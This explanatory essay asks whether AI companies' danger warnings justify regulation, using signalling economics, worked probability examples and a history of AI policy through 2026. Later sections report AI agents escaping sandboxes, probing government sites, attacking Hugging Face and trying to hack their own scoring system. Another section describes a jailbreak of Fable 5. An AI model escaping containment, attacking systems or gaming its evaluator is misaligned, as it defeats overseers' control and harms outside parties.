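Exaggerating a model's danger seems to weaken the case for binding rules, because the model is less dangerous than the company says. Yet many critics say that a company willing to mislead the public about danger needs more regulation. These views conflict less than they appear to, because the first can be about limits on what a company may release and the second about requirements that it prove its claims.

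### The direct argument

The simplest case for regulation rests on accepting the company's claims as true. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this case in June 2026, two months after the company announced Claude Mythos Preview. He wrote that "the risks are clearly here" and that transparency rules were no longer enough. He wanted the government to regulate advanced models like aircraft, with compulsory testing and the power to block or reverse a release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists the risks he wanted tests to cover: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

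A legislator could put the argument like this:

1. The company says that its model could cause serious harm.
2. The company knows the model better than anyone else does.
3. Voluntary safeguards are not enough for a danger of that size.
4. So the law should bind the company.

People often misreport what AI companies have claimed. Headlines left out the hedges in OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, and no AI company ever claimed to have broken RSA. Even an accurately reported claim may be much broader than the test behind it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* advises policymakers to ask what a company is claiming, what it tested and whether the two match. It criticizes companies for testing narrow tasks and then claiming broad abilities such as "reasoning". Claims about danger can also go beyond what was tested. For example, taking over a simulated network doesn't show that a model could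 shut down a hospital.

The company knows its model best, but the harm a model does also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well their targets defend themselves. A hospital's technicians, for example, know more about its unpatched computers than Anthropic does. Relying on the company's knowledge also assumes that the company says what it knows, which anyone who suspects exaggeration doubts.

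The argument depends mostly on its premise about voluntary safeguards. A claim that a model is dangerous can't on its own support that premise, because a company might build something dangerous and guard it well. The usual reason to doubt voluntary safeguards is that the company pays for them while other people suffer much of the harm if they fail, so even a well-meaning company may spend too little. Accidents such as the Hugging Face breach are better evidence than warnings because outsiders can confirm them without trusting anyone's forecast.

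Even if every premise is true, the argument doesn't establish which law a legislator should pass. A rule has to reduce the harm at a reasonable cost, and it has to bind competitors that have issued no warnings. The company's warning may also distort priorities. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argues in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that talk of human extinction is drawing attention away from existing harms, such as the use of AI in war.

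The argument is much stronger when people with nothing to sell agree with the company. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The survey is a good reason not to dismiss the danger as a corporate invention. But it is weak evidence about any particular model, and a regulator deciding whether to block a release needs evidence about that model.

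### The dilemma argument

Another argument is meant to hold whether or not the company's claims are true. Sam Altman said he was "scared" of GPT-5's capabilities, but many users were disappointed when OpenAI released it in August 2025. In *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), the organisational consultant Said Kaymakci argued that if OpenAI had knowingly oversold its technology, it had come close to securities fraud and put at risk an economy that had invested heavily in such promises. If OpenAI really was close to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, he found that "even more alarming", because a company that had bungled a product launch would be in charge of it.

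One argument for binding regulation is that the law should step in whether or not the company's claim is true. If the claim is true, the product is dangerous and needs rules, and if it is false, the company can't be trusted to govern itself. This argument is attractive to a lawmaker who has no way to determine what the model can do.

One weakness is that a company can make a false claim through an honest mistake. That is a reason for someone else to check the company's tests, but not much of a reason to doubt its character.

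A more serious weakness is that "the law should step in" means different things depending on whether the claim is true. Suppose a garden centre advertises a fertiliser so powerful that it could blow up a house. If this is true, the government should restrict who can buy it. If it is false, restricting sales would protect nobody, and the government should punish the false advertising instead. An inspector has to test a sample to find out which response is right.

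If an AI company's claim of serious danger is true, it supports limits on the model, such as compulsory safeguards or a ban on release, while a false claim supports penalties for misleading the public, audits and outside testing. Only outside testing makes sense in both cases, so it is the most that the dilemma can justify before anyone knows whether the claim is true. Kaymakci's proposals for independent audits, whistleblower protection and "Truth-in-AI" laws fit his argument well, but he goes further and asks for a federal board that can pause or recall systems, a power that would be unnecessary if the systems were harmless.

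Exaggerating a danger may not show that a company can't govern itself, since the same company might be careful with its safeguards or even overdo them. But self-regulation depends heavily on the company's own statements, and if those are unreliable, the public gets little from it. Statements can also be unreliable because they are too reassuring, as Anthropic's were in its August 2026 risk report.

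The dilemma also catches only companies that speak. One that builds a dangerous model and says nothing about it escapes entirely.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if it takes no money or effort to send, nobody can verify it and it commits the sender to nothing. Such a message can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company choosing between two jobs for a worker. One job needs high ability, and an able person would be bored and perform badly in the other. If the worker would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, so the company can believe her.

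If the demanding job pays more and Rayco can't easily monitor Sally's work, she will want that job whatever her ability. She will then claim to be able whether or not she is, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim. In a middle case, Sally wants to exaggerate a little, but not so much that she lands in a job she can't handle. Rayco can then learn roughly how able she is. Krishna and Morgan (2018), in *Cheap Talk*, summarise the general result that the more biased an expert is, the noisier the information.

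If an AI company gains from seeming powerful whatever its model can do, it has a reason to claim that the model is powerful even when it isn't. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that warnings of extinction also advertise the technology's extraordinary power. If so, issuing a warning may not harm the company.

However, customers and investors may reward a company for seeming powerful, while regulators may burden it for seeming dangerous. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that adding a second audience can make a speaker either more or less honest.

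Some invented figures show how this could work for AI. A company with a dangerous model gains $20 million from customers and investors if they believe its warning. A company with a harmless model gains only $5 million from a false warning, because customers soon notice how weak the model is. If warnings don't lead to regulation, both companies warn, and nobody can tell from the warnings which model is dangerous. If every company that warns must comply with rules costing $15 million, the company with the dangerous model still comes out $5 million ahead, but the other would lose $10 million, so it stays quiet. People can then believe the warning. If the rules cost $25 million, neither company warns. In this example, warnings are informative only when the rules cost between $5 million and $20 million.

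A company risks little by warning of danger, or by asking for regulation, where governments are unlikely to act. President Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX", and American companies that warn of danger have had little reason to expect federal regulation as a result. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes fines tied to a company's global revenue. These would be expensive if Congress adopted them, but Anthropic loses little by proposing them while Congress does not.

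A costly signal is an action that would be too expensive for the sender if its message were false. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in the 1970s to explain why workers pay for education. Econlib's *Michael Spence* explains that employers can't see how productive applicants are, but productive applicants can show it by getting a degree. *Signaling*, a set of lecture slides, says this works only if the signal costs enough to deter low-ability workers but not high-ability ones. An expensive signal that everyone can still afford doesn't show which workers are more productive.

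CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI and describes four kinds of cost. A company can tie its hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink money into a testing facility, for example, or accept instalment costs, such as years of regular verification by outsiders. It can also accept a reducible cost, which it pays now but may recover later, for instance by investing in models whose reasoning people can inspect.

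*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused work on training its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The Chinese-language article *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026) adds that OpenAI stopped one stage of training its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold after that. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Slowing down was more expensive than making a claim, and it came at an awkward time because investors were already disappointed with OpenAI's growth.

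Liu quotes sceptics who pointed out that a company could cite safety to explain a training run that had simply gone badly, and that outsiders couldn't tell the difference. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI paused training again in September, after its agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways. That month Altman also discussed a joint pause with rival companies. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that OpenAI was so short of computing power at the time that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A pause is weaker evidence of concern about safety when the company also needs the chips for something else.

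The pauses are still better evidence than another essay would have been, because they followed incidents that other organisations could confirm and they delayed future products. But even a perfect signal of sincerity shows only that the company believes its warning, which could still be wrong.

### How much a warning should change a lawmaker's mind

Exaggeration makes a warning less informative, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 of every 100 advanced models are dangerous. Before hearing anything else, a lawmaker should put the chance that a new model is dangerous at 20%.

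Suppose 20 out of 100 models are dangerous, and a careful company issues warnings for 90% of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, 10% of the safe ones. It gives 18 correct warnings and 8 false ones. Of the 26 models with warnings, 18 are dangerous, so a warning raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 69%.

Another company warns just as often when there is danger, but because it likes attention, it also warns about 60% of its safe models. It gives the same 18 correct warnings along with 48 false ones, so the chance of danger after a warning is 27% (18 of 66).

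Suppose an outside test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Of those 66 models, it would flag on average 14.4 of the 18 dangerous ones and 4.8 of the 48 safe ones. A flagged model would therefore have a 75% chance of being dangerous.

| What the lawmaker knows | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| The careful company has warned | 69% |
| The exaggerating company has warned | 27% |
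| The exaggerating company has warned and the test flags the model | 75% |
| The exaggerating company has warned and the test clears the model | 8% |
| The test flags a model, with no information about warnings | 67% |

Suppose also that a rule costs $1 billion for each model it covers and would prevent $3 billion of harm if the model is dangerous. The rule is worth its cost when the chance of danger is above one in three. A warning from the careful company justifies the rule, but the same warning from the exaggerating company does not justify it without support from the outside test, even if this model really is dangerous.

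The exaggerating company could give false warnings about up to 45% of its safe models before its warnings stopped justifying this rule, so a moderate amount of hype does not defeat the case for it. The company's warning still raises the chance of danger slightly, from 20% to 27%. Hype would be evidence that a model is safe only if the company warned more often about safe models than about dangerous ones.

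The test alone does nearly as well (67%) as the careful company's warning (69%), and it works whether or not the company is candid. This assumes that the test's errors are independent of the company's. The result is less informative if the company picks the questions, or if the model can recognise a test and behave better during it.

The one-in-three threshold matters as much as the probabilities. If the rule would prevent harm worth 20 times its cost, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 5%, and lawmakers wouldn't need a warning to justify it. Exaggeration most weakens the case for expensive rules against moderate harms. It matters much less for cheap precautions against catastrophe, where the case depends mostly on the prior probability and whether the precaution would work.

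### What false alarms do to later warnings

The example treats each warning separately, but people remember earlier ones. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, published in October 2026, the campaigner Ioan Marc Jones used the failure of past predictions to dismiss new ones. He wrote that there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Eight days later METR published its finding that AI was greatly accelerating Anthropic's research. This was the sort of evidence Jones had said didn't exist, although it was not full recursive self-improvement because people still directed the work.

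Researchers have studied this "cry wolf" effect most closely in weather forecasting. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with each area's false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. Where that ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people, other things being equal.

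*Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) found contrary evidence in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and neither their beliefs about false alarms nor their reports of taking shelter were related to their county's actual record. Deaths are a more reliable measure than survey answers. But if residents don't know how often local warnings fail, it is hard to see how the failures could make them complacent, so something else about the areas with more false alarms may explain part of the extra deaths there.

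People can also tire of accurate warnings. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) used mobile phone location data to study how civilians reacted to more than 3,000 alerts. People took shelter quickly at first and more slowly as the war went on, and the accuracy of the alerts did not explain the decline. The working paper version, *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, estimates that a sustained response would have avoided a further 8–15% of civilian casualties in the later periods.

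Warnings seem to work better when they state a probability. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked volunteers to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Both very high and very low rates of false alarms led to worse decisions. Reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference, but adding the probability of frost improved both the decisions and people's willingness to follow advice. In another experiment, *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* found that simply telling people to take precautions was less effective than giving them probabilities, because the false certainty of the instructions made the cry-wolf effect more likely. An AI company that wants lawmakers to listen to its next warning should probably give a probability and a date instead of presenting disaster as certain.

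These results apply only loosely to AI. A resident of Alabama may hear many tornado warnings and find out within an hour whether each was right. Legislators hear far fewer warnings about AI, may wait years for the outcome, and have staff who can look up the evidence.

The delay also supports the best reply to the false-alarm objection, which is that a warning can correctly predict where AI is heading but get the date wrong. A tornado that misses a town no longer threatens it, but a capability that AI lacks this year may arrive next year. People who warned in 2019 that computers would soon write convincing propaganda were early, and anyone who ignored every later warning for that reason would have forecast poorly.

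"Not yet" could excuse any failed prediction, so people who warn of a danger should say in advance what would count as progress towards it, and measurements should then move that way. Measurements of hacking ability have done so, as the rise in AISI's test scores shows. If someone keeps postponing the predicted date without such a trend, their warning deserves less attention each time. Timing matters to lawmakers even when the direction is right, because a rule that comes five years early imposes costs for five years before it is needed. An early warning is therefore a better reason to train inspectors and design tests than to ban a model.

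A false alarm is not always a mistake. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers usually set safety alarms to go off at the slightest irregularity, accepting many false alarms in order to miss very few real events. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* describes the evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière in 1976–77. No eruption followed, yet later reviewers judged the evacuation justified, while the failures to warn before the eruptions at Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019 drew lasting criticism. A company whose warnings all came true would probably be warning too seldom. This kind of caution becomes exaggeration when the company doesn't admit how uncertain it is. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) likewise advises agencies to be transparent, which can limit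 scepticism about the message and its source.

### Requiring tests before the answer is known

Lawmakers who are unsure whether to believe a company's warnings can pay to have its models tested. The invented figures above give a rough idea of how much that testing is worth. The exaggerating company has warned about 66 models, of which 18 are dangerous. With no rule, those 18 cause $54 billion of harm. A rule covering all 66 costs $66 billion. If lawmakers test every model and apply the rule only to those the test flags, the rule costs $19.2 billion and the dangerous models the test misses cause $10.8 billion of harm, for a total of $30 billion. Testing therefore saves $24 billion compared with having no rule, or about $360 million per model, and is worthwhile if each test costs less than that.

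Real tests cost far less than that, but the harm a real rule would prevent is much harder to estimate. Still, information is most valuable when the decision is close and a mistake would have serious consequences. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues similarly for requiring companies to disclose more about how they use AI to do AI research. A "low-regret" policy is one that lawmakers would still be content with if the danger proved smaller than they feared.

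It is better to base a testing requirement on something a company can't change by choosing its words, such as the amount of computing used in training. If the government tests only the models that companies have warned about, it penalizes companies for being honest and gives the rest a reason to keep quiet. A company's warning can still affect which dangers the testers examine first.

Compulsory testing of AI is less settled than Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests. Aviation inspectors have decades of accident records and broadly agree on what an aircraft must withstand, but nobody has comparable standards for AI. A tester can report how often a model takes over a simulated network, but someone still has to judge what rate makes the model too dangerous to sell. Qualified auditors are also scarce. An early version of California's SB 53 would have required outside audits only from 2030,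 to give what the California State Assembly called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. Legislators later removed the audit requirement altogether.

Passing a test can also create false confidence. In the worked example, 8% of the cleared models are still dangerous. These are good reasons to start by requiring companies to test their models and publish the results, and to reserve the power to block releases for models that clearly fail. They are weaker reasons for having no tests, since regulators would then have to rely on the company's account or on guesses about its honesty.

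### Penalties for misleading claims

Governments can also act directly against exaggeration, and existing laws cover some of it. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with promoting AI abilities they couldn't substantiate. One had called itself "the first regulated AI financial advisor". Weiner (2026), in *Inflated AI claims are under fire*, counts 51 AI-related class actions by investors over five years, most of which included allegations that a company had overstated what its AI could do. These allegations were not necessarily proven. Weiner, a lawyer who defends companies in such cases, says early disputes were often about whether the AI existed, while newer ones tend to be about whether it makes any difference to the business.

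Under consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising. In September 2024 it announced a settlement with DoNotPay, which had sold "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer.

These laws suit claims that a product is better than it is, but fit claims of danger poorly. A customer who pays for a robot lawyer and gets bad legal advice has an obvious complaint, but someone who hears that a model might help to build a weapon, and then finds that it can't, has usually lost nothing. An investor might say that the warning inflated the share price by making the company look more advanced than it was. The company would answer that it had disclosed a risk, as securities law encourages it to do. Danger claims also tend to be forecasts that use words like "could", and a court can rarely call these false. American securities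 law protects many forecasts that come with meaningful cautions, although not those made in a company's initial public offering.

California's SB 53 fits better because its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies whether or not anyone lost money. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the ban also covers what a company says about following its own safety framework. The state attorney general enforces the ban. The definition of catastrophic risk still limits what it covers. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, the definition excludes risk from information already available elsewhere in much the same form, and does not count a fall in share prices as property damage. A company could therefore greatly exaggerate its model's ability to crash the stock market without making a statement about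 catastrophic risk.

Proving exaggeration also requires evidence of what the company knew when it made the claim, and the best witnesses are usually its employees. A version of the bill that the California Legislature analysed specifically protected employees who reported false or misleading statements about how their company managed serious risks.

The main objection to such a ban is that it may discourage honest warnings. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that it would be safest for a company not to talk about catastrophic risk at all, especially when its view was unpopular. The law's good-faith exemption should reassure careful companies, and its fines are small for large developers. But lawyers tend to advise silence when speaking carries any risk and has no legal benefit. Large developers can't stay silent about everything, because SB 53 also requires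 transparency reports, but executives have no such duty to give interviews about a model still in training. The ban and the older laws also wouldn't cover a story like the RSA rumour, which outsiders exaggerated as they passed it on.

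## What governments did after alarming claims

Fortune broke the story of the Mythos leak on March 26, 2026. The next day, New York Governor Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act, which regulates that kind of model. The leak almost certainly didn't prompt New York to act, because Hochul had already signed the act in December and the March text only amended it.

A government action that follows a warning can have other causes, such as an accident in the same week or a plan that officials had ready for months. Early drafts help to tell these causes apart because they show what the government intended before the warning and what it changed afterwards.

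Official acts also differ in legal force. A statute lasts until legislators repeal it or a court strikes it down. An American president can act alone by instructing federal agencies through an executive order, but the next president can cancel it. Officials can sometimes use an existing law to give a binding order to one company.

### The warnings of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. Two weeks later Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July Amodei told the same subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks.

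The alarming claims were forecasts, and no serious accident had prompted them. Congress held more hearings but created no licensing agency. President Biden acted without Congress on October 30, issuing an executive order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president make demands on industry for national defence. The order legally required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government and share their safety test results, but it did not let officials block a release.

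Part of the order closely resembled the companies' warnings. It defined the models of most concern by whether they could help non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. Other parts, on discrimination and privacy, continued work that the White House had published in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. By 2023 officials could also try ChatGPT for themselves. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about an AI that gets out of control. The companies' warnings probably shaped the rules for advanced models, but Biden would probably have signed some order on AI without the warnings.

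President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Three days later he issued a replacement that effectively ended the testing requirements, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. This ended a plan for the Commerce Department to collect companies' results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the plan was meant to reveal the kind of risk that alarmed the same administration a year later.

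### California's vetoed bill

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and to keep the ability to shut a model down. From 2026, it would also have required them to hire outside auditors every year.

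The bill had a fairly direct link to the warnings of 2023. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that had organised the statement on extinction. But the pressure for the bill came mainly from campaigners and academics. OpenAI opposed it, although its chief executive had asked the Senate for licensing.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He wrote that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules based on evidence of how AI capabilities were developing.

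Amodei made a similar argument in Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposals. He wrote that nobody in 2023 and 2024 knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law could easily have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. He concluded that transparency was the right thing to ask for at the time.

California Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on AI, which they finished in June 2025. Legislators relied on it when they wrote SB 53, which became law more than two years after Sam Altman's Senate testimony. The law does not require a shutdown switch or an outside audit.

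### Mythos and the executive order of June 2026

Before the spring of 2026, the Trump administration had lifted export controls on AI chips and threatened to sue states that enforced their own AI laws, according to The Week's *AI*. The administration's tone changed after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. On a call with Altman, Amodei and other executives, Vice President JD Vance warned that criminals could use such a model to disable hospitals, water plants and small banks before local officials could react, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120.

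On May 5 the Commerce Department said that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements, according to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The next day Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was studying a process under which new models would be released to the public only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) says the purpose was to protect business and government networks from AI-related attacks. Other officials wanted the government to see new models first but not be able to stop their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

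Mythos was clearly a major cause of this activity. Platformer attributes the policy change to it, and AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* repeats a remark its author had heard, "No one cared about AI until Mythos." The remark is too strong. The White House's cyber office had been discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI that government bodies use, and a source told Axios for *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) that this work began before Mythos came out. Mythos seems to have widened a limited plan about the government's own software into a debate about every advanced model.

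Even so, the order nearly failed. The White House invited company leaders to watch Trump sign it on May 21, then cancelled about three hours before the ceremony, when some of them were already flying to Washington. Trump said he did not want to put America's lead over China at risk. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called him that morning to pass on a worry from parts of the industry that a voluntary review would become a licensing system. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's movement had urged him to make testing compulsory.

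Trump signed a revised order on June 2. The draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer released it to other trusted partners, and some in the industry had wanted 14 days. The signed version allows up to 30 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, directs the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of hacking ability and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose whether to give the government early access. Under a separate clause, the order does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for a new model. Its binding instructions apply to federal agencies, which must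 strengthen their own networks, set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and help bodies such as rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools.

The order does not mention Mythos, citing only "new national security considerations", but its contents fit the evidence about the model quite well. The UK's AI Security Institute had shown that Mythos could take over small, weakly defended networks, the kind that rural hospitals and local utilities tend to have. The order does not depend on Anthropic's untested forecast that such models would outpace defenders everywhere.

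### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that without an orderly process, the White House would improvise an excessive response to the next emergency, and 17 days later it did.

On June 9, Anthropic released a new model in two versions: Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners to use in defensive work, and Fable 5, a public version with much stronger safeguards. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government about the launch several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On June 10, Amodei published his proposal to let the government block dangerous models and asked for protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

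The following evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its own researchers. They had found a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards, and used it on Fable 5. At least five other companies also called. On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, someone from the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

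Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign staff in the United States, could use either model. The company had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

This was the most forceful step any American government had taken against an AI model, and its legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies, and on rules meant to keep goods from foreign military intelligence services. If the letter controlled the models themselves, it was the first time the department had treated an AI model as controlled technology. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had said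 in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not one. Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The government never published the letter. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the national security concern. Officials explained the directive mostly in anonymous remarks to journalists. One told Axios that officials did not regard other companies' models as threats because none surpassed Mythos. Another person familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" about the release. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic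 would fix the problem so that Fable could go back on sale.

The jailbreak was real but appears to have been minor. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models the company tried, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the report at Anthropic's request, thought the government's reaction was "way out of line" with its contents.

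The outcome supports Anthropic's account, although the company had an incentive to play down the problem and chose who saw the report. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, CAISI tested it, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Officials are unlikely to have accepted such a narrow fix within 18 days if they had evidence that Fable 5 gave users the full hacking ability of Mythos. The government may also have had a political motive for the controls. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that some people suspected the government of singling out the company.

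Amazon made the claim that set off the controls, but it would have meant little if officials had not already believed that Mythos was uniquely dangerous. Anthropic had done more than anyone to persuade them of that. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and wrote that "one reaps what one sows". Independent tests had largely confirmed the claims about Mythos, so it is unfair to call them fear mongering. But a company can't control what a government does with its warning. Amodei had asked for a statutory power with safeguards against arbitrary use, but two days later the government sent his company an unpublished letter.

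The controls also weakened the executive order's promise that nobody would need a licence. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that when the controls ended, Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. On June 26, another developer had launched its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. A person familiar with the matter had told Axios that companies now faced a "de-facto licensing regime" and would not dare to defy the White House. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to help test them and computing power for joint research, and repeated its call for Congress to put the rules into law.

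### The Hugging Face attack and the FRONTIER Act

In July OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to, and the attack was unrelated to their assigned task. The agents also tried to hack the system that scored their work. They hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

That same week, on July 23, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. A supporter quoted in a release from Trahan's office tied the bill to an advanced AI that had broken out of its developer's test environment "just this week".

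Most of the work on the FRONTIER Act came before the attack. Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call reported that Obernolte and Trahan had released a 269-page discussion draft, long expected in Washington, two days after Trump signed his June order. The draft covered jobs as well as safety and would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. The act turns one part of that draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

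The attack could therefore have influenced only the final revisions. One possible example is the deadline for companies to report a serious incident, which the sponsors cut from 15 days to 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this probably wise given that week's events. But New York had already chosen 72 hours, so the drafters may have copied its law. The introduced text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is time-stamped the morning before the bill's introduction, which left little time for changes. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who had backed the earlier draft, gave a reason for the bill that was unrelated to the attack. In a release from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, he said it would set uniform national standards instead of leaving the matter to fifty states.

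The bill goes well beyond the June order. Large developers would have to publish reports and undergo independent audits, and the government would keep a public register of them. According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, the commerce secretary could also suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, which the bill defines with the same thresholds as California's SB 53. Congress would be granting openly, and within limits, a power much like the one Lutnick improvised in June. Fable 5 would probably not have met the bill's standard for using that power.

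None of this is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed the bill still in committee in September. Any bill this Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse.

### September 2026 and the White House accord

Two months after the attack, Amodei (2026) changed his position, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He had never thought a pause made sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

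Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing far faster since about that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. METR confirmed a large speed-up at Anthropic in November. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but just as badly behaved, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. No published test supports a forecast that specific, but Amodei presented it as a worry, and the incident behind it had happened at a rival and was not in dispute.

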